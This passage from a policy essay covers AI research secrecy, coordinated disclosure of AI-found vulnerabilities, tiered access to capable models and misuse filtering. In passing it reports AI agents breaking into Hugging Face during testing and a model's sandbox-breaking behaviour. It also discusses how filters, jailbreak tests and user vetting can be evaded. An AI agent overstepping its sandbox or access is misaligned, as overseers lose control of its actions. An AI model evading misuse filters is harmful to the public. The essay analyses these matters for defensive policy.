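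Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, on the methods used in two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform that many operations in about 18 hours with less precise arithmetic, or about 35 hours otherwise. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need more chips to find out which are useful.

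Penalties could deter people whom inspectors would never find. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Criminalisation would probably deter companies and investors more than a hostile state or a researcher who believed in the cause.

All these estimates assume that people do the research. If AI systems take over most of it, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but very few people, so fewer could disclose it. Interviews would reveal less, and inspectors would have to rely more on finding chips and checking what models do. Scher is unsure how easy a ban would be to verify, and warns that governments could misuse the verification methods to surveil people or suppress legitimate research.

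### Deciding about a single paper

Even a regime that favours openness will sometimes have to decide whether to publish a particular result. Four questions help:

1. What would the paper enable someone to do that they cannot do now?
2. Which people or organisations could make use of it?
3. How soon would others discover it anyway?
4. Which partial release would keep most of the benefit?

Publishing a method that halves the computing needed to train a model would be like doubling the number of chips a state has hidden. Someone with 16 H100s could complete a run equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP in one to two years instead of two to four, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, but the finished model would probably still be out of date. If training efficiency normally improves threefold a year, the method equals about seven and a half months of progress, so keeping it secret would delay a covert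 project by roughly that long, or less if others found it.

A study might show that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Publishing the method would help a state little, because the state could probably work it out for itself, but it may help an individual a lot, because the method requires few chips. Developers and regulators also need to know that the safeguards fail. The researchers could publish that finding without the instructions and give the details to the developers.

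Reviewers can estimate how soon others would discover a result by finding out which groups are working on the same problem and how much computing power the experiments take. A small team can quickly repeat a discovery made on eight chips, but a result that appears only in very large training runs may stay secret for longer because few organisations can test it. If several groups are close to the same result, withholding the paper mostly keeps it from honest readers.

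Navaie proposes four levels of release for AI safety research, which would also suit other AI papers:

| Release | What readers receive | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, and results | Attackers gain little, or others will publish soon |
| Redacted | The findings, without the dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks | The public needs the conclusion but not the instructions |
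| Controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted researchers only | Someone independent has to check the result |
| Delayed | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, the material later | Developers need time to prepare, or governments need time to decide |

In Navaie's procedure, the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert decide together how much to release. They record who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of release they chose, and when they will reconsider. The record should also include an estimate of how soon others would make the same discovery, because this determines how long a delay is worthwhile.

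A public log lists the committee members and the kind of material they withheld. The entry has to be vague when knowing that a method exists would give a rival most of what it needs. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new. Critics can also object if a restriction continues past its review date, so the original committee cannot keep a paper secret indefinitely by letting the date pass.

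## Handling dangerous discoveries made with AI

AI systems make some discoveries that are dangerous in themselves, such as a flaw in a web server, a weakness in an encryption method or a change that would make a virus more harmful. An attacker may need no AI to exploit one of these, whereas a paper about training methods mostly helps people who have chips and want to build a model. But people can often fix what the discovery threatens, and publishing it then does little harm. Much of the risk depends on who learns of the discovery first and whether the fix is finished before everyone else finds out.

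### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. The maintainer writes a repair, called a patch, and the finder publishes the details later. Publication warns users, and a deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act on the report. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders by convention publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

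Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the steps the company will follow from January 2027:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw, and Anthropic sends the maintainer a report, with a possible patch if it has one.
2. If the maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days.
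4. Full technical details generally wait until 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or a temporary defence within seven days.

### More flaws than people can repair

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic judged that the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

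Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla could do this because it was repairing its own code. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and they have less time for repairs.

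Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source projects. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
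| Reported flaws with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

The real backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller than the count. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, many of the flaws are minor, and 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check. But the count leaves out flaws that maintainers have not heard about. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent, while roughly 28,000 had been neither reviewed nor reported.

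Anthropic therefore holds a long list of unrepaired flaws in software that much of the internet uses, which would be very valuable to a thief. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code of the kind inspectors could use to check AI data centres. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the finding, but hashes don't protect the list from theft.

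### What slows the repairs

Assessing a vulnerability report often takes longer than writing the patch. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. The curl team stopped accepting security reports for July 2026 because it needed a rest. At OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, security reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. By the project's own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, it received just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 of which led to a published vulnerability.

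Maintainers benefit more from a finder who checks findings carefully than from one who reports everything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* gives the original number as 9,791 and states that each report included a proposed fix. Developers had fixed 55 of the 99 by mid-November. That rate is much higher than Anthropic's 12 per cent, though six projects are too few for a fair comparison.

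Many reports are also duplicates. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained that his private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools and finding the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they are also evidence that an attacker with a similar tool would find those flaws.

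The American government began a programme called Gold Eagle in July to create a central clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. The clearinghouse could remove duplicates and send the worst flaws to maintainers first. It would also give officials early knowledge of flaws that their own hackers could use, and the Defense Department is among the expected participants. A rule that every report must reach the maintainer within a few days would limit the temptation to delay reports so that those hackers could use the flaws. A joint American and Chinese regime would need such a rule even more, because each government would suspect the other of using flaws in attacks before reporting them.

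### The argument over shorter deadlines

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker finds it too, which becomes more likely the longer it is kept secret. For illustration, if an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw each month, the chance over three months is about 6 per cent. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the three-month chance is about 49 per cent, and cutting the wait to one month lowers it to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives more frequent rediscovery as a reason for ending the company's 90-day deadline, but does not state a rate.

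Google's security research team, Project Zero, is making a similar change more slowly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would wait 90 days before publishing flaws for now, then shorten the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team will usually publish flaws whether or not the vendor has fixed them.

A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, since publishing an unrepaired flaw reveals it to every attacker. Vendors warned Google that some companies might stop trying, or might fix a minor flaw that has a deadline before a worse one that doesn't. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic's record supports the doubts about maintainers' capacity. In November, it still hadn't published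 some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

After a patch, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details, while Project Zero has dropped its waiting period because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The wait still hinders attackers who lack a good enough model, but that group is shrinking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that a Chinese open-weight model released in June had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the Chinese developer held back the weights of its next version for two weeks because of that version's hacking ability.

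A head start of about four months would not give defenders enough time to clear a backlog that takes years. A regime that also slowed the followers would lengthen the head start, but maintainers would still need more people to use the extra time well.

### The cryptography dispute

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses the method, whereas a flaw in a program usually affects only that program. Fixing the weakness means replacing the method everywhere.

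Anthropic openly published its first findings of this kind in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing ideal because organisations were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. AI codebreaking could test those methods before everyone depended on them.

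While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the American government. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), citing a New York Times report, says the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted only small, defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with it.

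On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum methods, though it and two other American agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public does not have to rely on the companies' word alone.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to understand a discovery and repair what it affects. But Goldwasser argues that encryption has become strong because researchers keep attacking it openly, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

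The companies took the same position the next day in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They had restricted access to the findings and would not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They announced no pause, and on 6 December AFP reported that they appeared to be continuing their tests. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, that both would move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027.

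Goldwasser's argument is strong against a general pause, because a pause at two American companies would not bind a foreign laboratory. It is weaker against the narrower request that HeadTopics describes. Each new weakness is another secret to keep until it is fixed, and a small team is less likely to leak it. The companies already restrict who can see the findings, so the main disagreement may be about how far the NSA should control the work. The NSA has good reasons to protect American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes and may want to keep some weaknesses for itself. Goldwasser also has an interest, as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

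Post-quantum methods can already replace the weakened ones, but installing them everywhere will take years. The American government has brought its deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of web traffic, has moved its target from 2029 to 2027, and that post-quantum methods already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

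New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. Keeping the attack secret protects those messages for as long as the secret lasts. Announcing that a weakness exists makes the secret harder to keep, because rivals learn that a search is worthwhile. But without a warning, few organisations would hurry to replace their systems.

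Anthropic made the opposite choice about another finding, and on 30 November it published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum methods. The attack endangered nobody because it would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and publishing it let organisations take it into account when choosing a replacement.

### Biological findings and training data

No one can patch a biological vulnerability the way a maintainer patches software. If a model found a change that made a virus more dangerous, defenders might need years to develop a vaccine, and they might fail. A fixed publication deadline would then be reckless. The finder could instead tell the few health authorities and laboratories able to work on detection or treatment, and leave the method out of any public warning.

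Some biosecurity researchers would rather keep models from learning the most hazardous material at all, because repairing a model afterward is so uncertain. One proposal is to rank biological datasets by danger, much as biosafety rules rank laboratories. Most data would stay open, but only approved users could work with the top tier, which would include detailed measurements of what makes a virus spread or cause severe disease.

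A developer can also restrict the knowledge inside a model. *Five Things*, a biosecurity newsletter, describes GRAM, a method tested by Anthropic and AE Studio (mattsbiodefense, 2026). During training, GRAM steers knowledge of a chosen subject, such as virology, into a separate set of weights that the developer can later delete. In the tests, GRAM restricted that knowledge about as well as leaving the data out of training, and the knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning than it was with an earlier method of making a model forget. A developer could keep the complete version for vetted scientists and give everyone else the reduced one.

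Scientists who track epidemics or design vaccines need much of the same data. Waiting for approval could delay them by weeks during an outbreak, and a small laboratory in a poor country might never be approved. The newsletter mattsbiodefense argues that misuse classifiers already block harmless biology questions, which drives both honest and malicious users to less restricted models. It therefore prefers GRAM, and recommends that developers apply it to specialised biological models as well. The trade-off is harder for those models, because a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is of little use for designing vaccines against them.

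Restricting data works best before it is published. Once a dataset is public, other developers can train on copies, and a model with internet access can look up what it was not trained on. A regulator therefore gains most by controlling new measurements, and restricting published ones would hinder scientists for little benefit.

### Choosing a rule for each discovery

The right rule depends on whether a repair exists and how long it takes to reach users.

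| Discovery | Likely repair time | Whom to tell first | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an online service | Days | The service's owner | Everything, soon after the repair |
| Flaw in open-source software | Days to write, often months to install | The maintainer, with a tested patch | The patch and a warning, then the details |
| Flaw in equipment that is hard to update | Months or years | The manufacturer and operators | Ways to limit the damage; details much later |
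| Weakness in encryption now in use | Years | Governments, standards bodies and large providers | The warning and the replacement, without the method |
| Attack on a method nobody uses yet | None needed | Its designers | Everything |
| Way to make a pathogen more dangerous | Years, or never | A few laboratories and health authorities | Only what defenders need |

These rules assume that the flaw will be fixed before an attacker finds it. If others are likely to find it first, the finder should warn users early and tell them how to reduce the danger, for example by switching off the affected feature. Signs that this is likely include duplicate reports and an open-weight model that can already find the flaw in a test.

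Someone also has to decide when the secrecy ends. A company may want to keep a weakness secret to avoid embarrassment, and an intelligence agency may want to exploit it, so neither should decide alone. As with withheld papers, a second body could review each secret on a fixed date. It would need its own technical staff and the power to order disclosure to the people who can fix the weakness.

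## Deciding who may use the most capable models

A developer that has secured a model's weights still has to decide who may use the model and with which safeguards. One option is tiered access, which gives users different models or permissions depending on who they are and what they need. This can help because honest and malicious users may send the same request, and knowing who sent it can be the only way to tell them apart.

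### From internal use to general release

The narrowest choice is to keep a model inside the company. Staff can study it, and outsiders cannot open an account under false pretences or train a copy on its answers. But spies can still try to steal the weights, and employees can still misuse the model. A model can also cause harm during testing, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic says keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use also keeps the model from outside defenders who could benefit from it. It makes most sense while a company is still testing a model. If it goes on for long, outsiders need some way to check what the company is doing.

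The next step is to give selected defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the project grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. Between April and July its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). When partners repair a flaw before others get a similar model, attackers can no longer exploit it.

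In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks objects that giving 200 organisations a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry". This underrates partners such as Apple and Microsoft, whose repairs protect many people who never use the model. But the objection is fair for a hospital that runs its own old software and has to find the flaws itself.

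Admitting verified professionals would give that hospital's security staff access, but it would also require vetting thousands of applicants, some of whom would lie. The alternative is to admit everyone and rely on misuse classifiers, which must assess requests with little information about who sent them. Nearly all ordinary users would then get the help they want, but some terrorists may get it too. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including weapons engineering and propaganda.

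### One model under two names

Anthropic now uses two of these levels for a single model. In June 2026 it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

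The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this design. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology requests. A weaker answer annoys an honest user less than a refusal does, but switching models is safe only if the substitute is below the danger threshold, so the developer has to test that model too.

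Fable 5 at first blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic wanted to release it quickly and had not yet narrowed the filters. An anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the restrictions stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. In August Anthropic changed the filters, which cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*. That answers most of the complaint about everyday questions, but professional biologists still have to apply for access.

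Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean that the filters have become more accurate or more lenient. To find out which, someone has to measure how many harmful requests now get through.

In June, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This is a sensible precaution because a criminal who took over a biologist's account would get no extra help with hacking.

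### What Anthropic unlocks for security workers

Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026 and merged with Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the programme exists because the filters on the public models block most security work, and defenders need the most capable tools too. The second of its three tiers has "red team" in its name, which means a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

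| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams protecting systems they own or maintain; some small security firms, open-source maintainers and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, and security testing firms | Authorised trial break-ins and simulated attacks as well | Up to a few weeks |
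| Specialized Access | A limited group authorised to test power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and similar systems | The fewest blocks | In depth, with the American government |

An organisation submits one application with details that let Anthropic verify the organisation and the person applying. It describes its security work and attests that it has the security controls its tier requires. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's main business is cyber defence, whether someone might divert the capability, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

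Anthropic tested what each permission is worth by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, each with several stages, and five attempts at each:

- With no special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request.
- Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model succeeded 34 times.

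The last result is a success rate of 68 per cent. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 67.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Moving to the better model therefore adds about nine percentage points, while lifting the blocks adds 68. For this kind of work, the user's permissions matter far more than the model. An impostor who passed the red-team check would get nearly all the model's ability, although Anthropic still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware at every tier below the top one.

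Approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Anthropic keeps records of their requests and by default has people review those its software flags. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time. A user who loses access still has any attack tool the model has already written, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the check before approval.

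A thief who steals an approved user's login avoids that check. Anthropic therefore gives Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that fake websites cannot capture and to stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to send requests. Until then, each key expires after seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, long enough to do damage but too short for the thief to rely on.

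### OpenAI's programmes and the government's trusted partners

OpenAI's main scheme for biologists admits only organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of the applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved customers can use OpenAI's main models for work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

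The terms make the customer responsible for much of the policing, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a stolen login. OpenAI can then suspend or end access without a refund and take legal action. If someone uses the customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim, the customer must pay the costs. A drug company can accept that risk more easily than a small university can.

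A further programme offers selected institutions a less restricted service. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the institution must already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews its biosafety and security controls. GPT-6 Cyber is a version for security work. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account behaviour and vet users who want advanced capabilities.

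Executive Order 14409 brings the American government into these decisions, and its provisions on early access for trusted partners would extend the idea behind Glasswing to other developers. A government can check candidates against intelligence that no company has, but it can also favour its own contractors or firms that have supported the party in power. The nearest working example is Anthropic's top tier, where the company and American officials review each applicant together. Existing Glasswing members enter that tier without a new review for the models they already use, so the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring keep an advantage over later applicants.

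Publishing the criteria, and the number of applicants refused under each, would make favouritism easier to detect. Refused applicants also need a way to appeal to someone other than the seller and the officials who refused them. The order's framework is voluntary and gives officials little power to punish a partner that abuses its access, so punishment would probably have to come through the developer's contract and criminal law.

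### Plan A's three tiers

The company schemes sort people. Plan A mainly sorts uses.

| Risk | Uses | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research and development | Research data centres, under strict controls | All activity goes into the site's internal databases, and whatever enters or leaves also goes into a public record |
| High | Making robots, chips or chip-making machines; research in dangerous fields, such as that relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data centres | The site logs everything the AI does in these fields |
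| Lower | Everything else, including most chatbots and office work | Inference data centres | Users may ask for no records, but only with models behind the frontier |

Guards would carry copies of all the high-risk records, and some of the others, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study. Moving them physically is slow, but these records would be worth stealing because they would describe dangerous biology in detail. Refusals and misuse classifiers would apply even where the site kept no records.

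The system works only if it puts each request in the right tier. Someone planning an attack has an incentive to describe virus research as ordinary medicine, so the filters in the lowest tier have to recognise work that belongs in a higher one. A user who splits a project into harmless-looking requests is especially hard to catch without records, because nobody can later connect the requests.

Plan A therefore keeps records of all work with the newest models. Anthropic similarly began requiring 30 days of records for Mythos-class models, including Fable, in June, but it allows exceptions that Plan A would not. Eligible customers in the security programme who already use Claude without records can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement is ready. The replacement would store records on the customer's own systems, where Anthropic's software would check them automatically. That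 would protect a company's trade secrets, but it would also leave evidence of a dishonest customer's misuse in that customer's hands.

Plan A's rule about records depends on whether a model is behind the frontier. When a better model arrives, the old one therefore becomes eligible for use without records, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A regime could fix this by adding a capability threshold that requires records for any use of a model that can help substantially with a biological attack, however old the model is.

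### An application from a small virus laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory in a middle-income country applies to use a model with the biology safeguards lifted. It has eight staff, studies a virus spread by mosquitoes, and wants help analysing samples and comparing possible vaccines. It can offer several kinds of evidence, but none is enough to decide whether it should get access.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
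|---|---|---|
| The university confirms that the applicant works there | Identity and employer | A real employee can have hidden aims |
| Papers published over several years | Skill and a lasting interest in the subject | An attacker with the right training would have these too |
| Approval by a biosafety committee | The laboratory has permission for this project and some supervision | The approval does not cover work that the committee never hears about |
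| A letter from the health ministry or a foreign funder | Others rely on the work | The ministry's own government might be running a weapons programme |

The simplest impostor invents a laboratory or uses a real scientist's name, and a careful reviewer can catch that by contacting the university independently. A real scientist with bad intentions is much harder to detect, because all the documents are genuine. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid where they were and what their work was for. One reached Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve, through computers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform for life scientists, whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Confirming that those users were scientists would not have revealed their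 intentions, and neither would their military ties, since armies also fund vaccine research.

A small laboratory may fail a check for reasons unrelated to danger. OpenAI's terms mention separating the duties of people with privileged access, which is hard when one professor runs the laboratory, manages the accounts and supervises everyone in it.

The cost of each mistake depends on how rare impostors are. For illustration, suppose that one in 1,000 applicants is an impostor, and that a strict check rejects 90 per cent of impostors and 10 per cent of honest laboratories. Suppose also that access raises an impostor's chance of releasing a dangerous virus by one in 1,000. With Righetti's figures for the chance of an epidemic and the deaths it would cause, the expected harm from admitting one impostor is:

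0.001 × 0.2 × 2,500,000 = 500 deaths

Among 1,000 applicants, the check would prevent 450 expected deaths and turn away about 100 honest laboratories. It would be worth having unless those refusals caused more than about 4.5 deaths each on average. Most would cause far fewer, but refusing a laboratory that was tracking a new outbreak might cause more. If only one applicant in 10,000 were an impostor, the threshold would fall to 0.45 deaths per refusal. It would also fall if impostors could get nearly as much help from an open-weight model, because access to the restricted model would then add less to their chances of success.

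The calculation compares a strict check with none, but the reviewer has better options than full access or refusal. The laboratory could get help with analysing samples and comparing vaccines while the filters kept blocking work that would make a virus spread more easily. Named staff could have access for six months, with all their use recorded, and then reapply. If the university and an independent scientist both confirmed the project, a limited grant would probably be better than a refusal. An honest laboratory would still get everything it had asked for, and an impostor would gain less than from full access.

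### Whom the schemes leave out

Independent researchers get the least access. In Anthropic's security programme they can apply only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI's biology schemes are for organisations. This is partly justified, because an employer can supervise its staff and has a reputation to protect. But people working alone discover many important software flaws, and a record of reporting flaws responsibly is better evidence that such a person can be trusted than an employer's name would be.

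Price and verification are both obstacles for scientists in poorer countries. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) offered 10,000 seats to scientists around the world, free or at a discount, for a year. The offer helps with price, but it does little for a laboratory that reviewers cannot easily verify, or one whose government might force it to share what it learns. In the second case the reviewer is judging the country, so the laboratory can do nothing to change the result.

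Foreign users can also lose access through no fault of their own. Soon after Fable 5 appeared, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company took Fable and Mythos offline. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable worldwide after the controls were lifted. In the meantime, a foreign bank that relied on Fable for its defences would have had to manage without it. An international regime could promise verified defenders notice before they lose access, or continued use of the previous model, unless they had broken the rules.

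Some of those denied access to a model could still use its results. Anthropic's business customers can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5.2 scan their code, even if they are not in the verification programme. Approved security firms can also apply to run a model on a customer's systems, if the customer receives only a finished product, such as a report or repaired code, and never sends requests to the model. A regional health institute could do the same for small laboratories. The reviewer would then vet one institute thoroughly instead of 50 laboratories superficially, though a corrupt employee at the institute could do more harm.

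### Broad access as a safeguard

Plan A argues that wide access is itself a protection. People learn much more about a model by using it than by reading a company's description or test results, so wide access lets more people notice that a model is dangerous or that its maker has misled the public. It also makes it less likely that a few people will hold a great advantage over everyone else. If several companies in different countries sell similar models, customers who distrust one can switch to another.

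In cybersecurity, this fits Boehm's argument that defenders everywhere need the tools attackers will have. The argument is weaker in biology, where there is no quick patch. Plan A allows for this difference by keeping records of dangerous biological research while letting most people use AI freely.

The access that companies sell today protects people only weakly, because the models refuse some requests and, in a crisis, the company or its government could change what they do for everyone. Most of the benefit of broad access would remain if the public could use a filtered model and enough independent experts could use the full one. Critics could then examine how a model behaves without every user being able to ask it for help with a pathogen.

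### Who should decide that the filters are good enough

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This closes the widest of the four access levels for those models, but leaves open who decides whether the filters have improved enough.

Anthropic knows its filters best, but it earns money by releasing models, and the pressure to release will grow if competitors do not wait. The launch of Fable 5 shows why the company's own tests are not enough. A public contest with rewards produced no universal jailbreak, a way past the filters that works on almost any request, in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first trial. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such methods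 completely, and that the aim is to make them slow and difficult enough for the company to catch the people who use them.

That is a reasonable aim, but "slow and costly enough" needs a number, and Anthropic should not be the only one to choose it. A regulator could set the standard before testing begins. It might specify how many days the filters must withstand skilled testers, how much harmful help the testers may obtain, and what share of honest requests the filters may block. Without the last condition, a company could pass by blocking nearly everything. Government testers such as CAISI or the British institute could then run the tests, with enough time and the authority to publish the result.

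No law yet requires Anthropic to accept such a verdict, although Amodei's proposal would give regulators the power to require it. The standard would also have to bind Anthropic's competitors. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers will use that one, and Anthropic's hold will mainly affect its own customers.

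## Detecting and stopping misuse by users

Any access scheme will let in some people who intend harm, and almost anyone can use the public version of a model. The provider of a hosted model can still refuse harmful requests, detect patterns of misuse and block the users responsible. No single check is reliable enough, so providers use several in a row.

### One request, layer by layer

In May 2026 a user asked Claude for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. The planned research would have altered the virus in ways that might help vaccine designers but might also make it more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what happened next. A request like this can meet six layers:

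1. The model itself may refuse, because developers train it to turn down dangerous requests.
2. A misuse classifier reads the request and the answer and can block either. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange about this application.
3. Software looks for patterns across an account's requests, since one request may reveal little.
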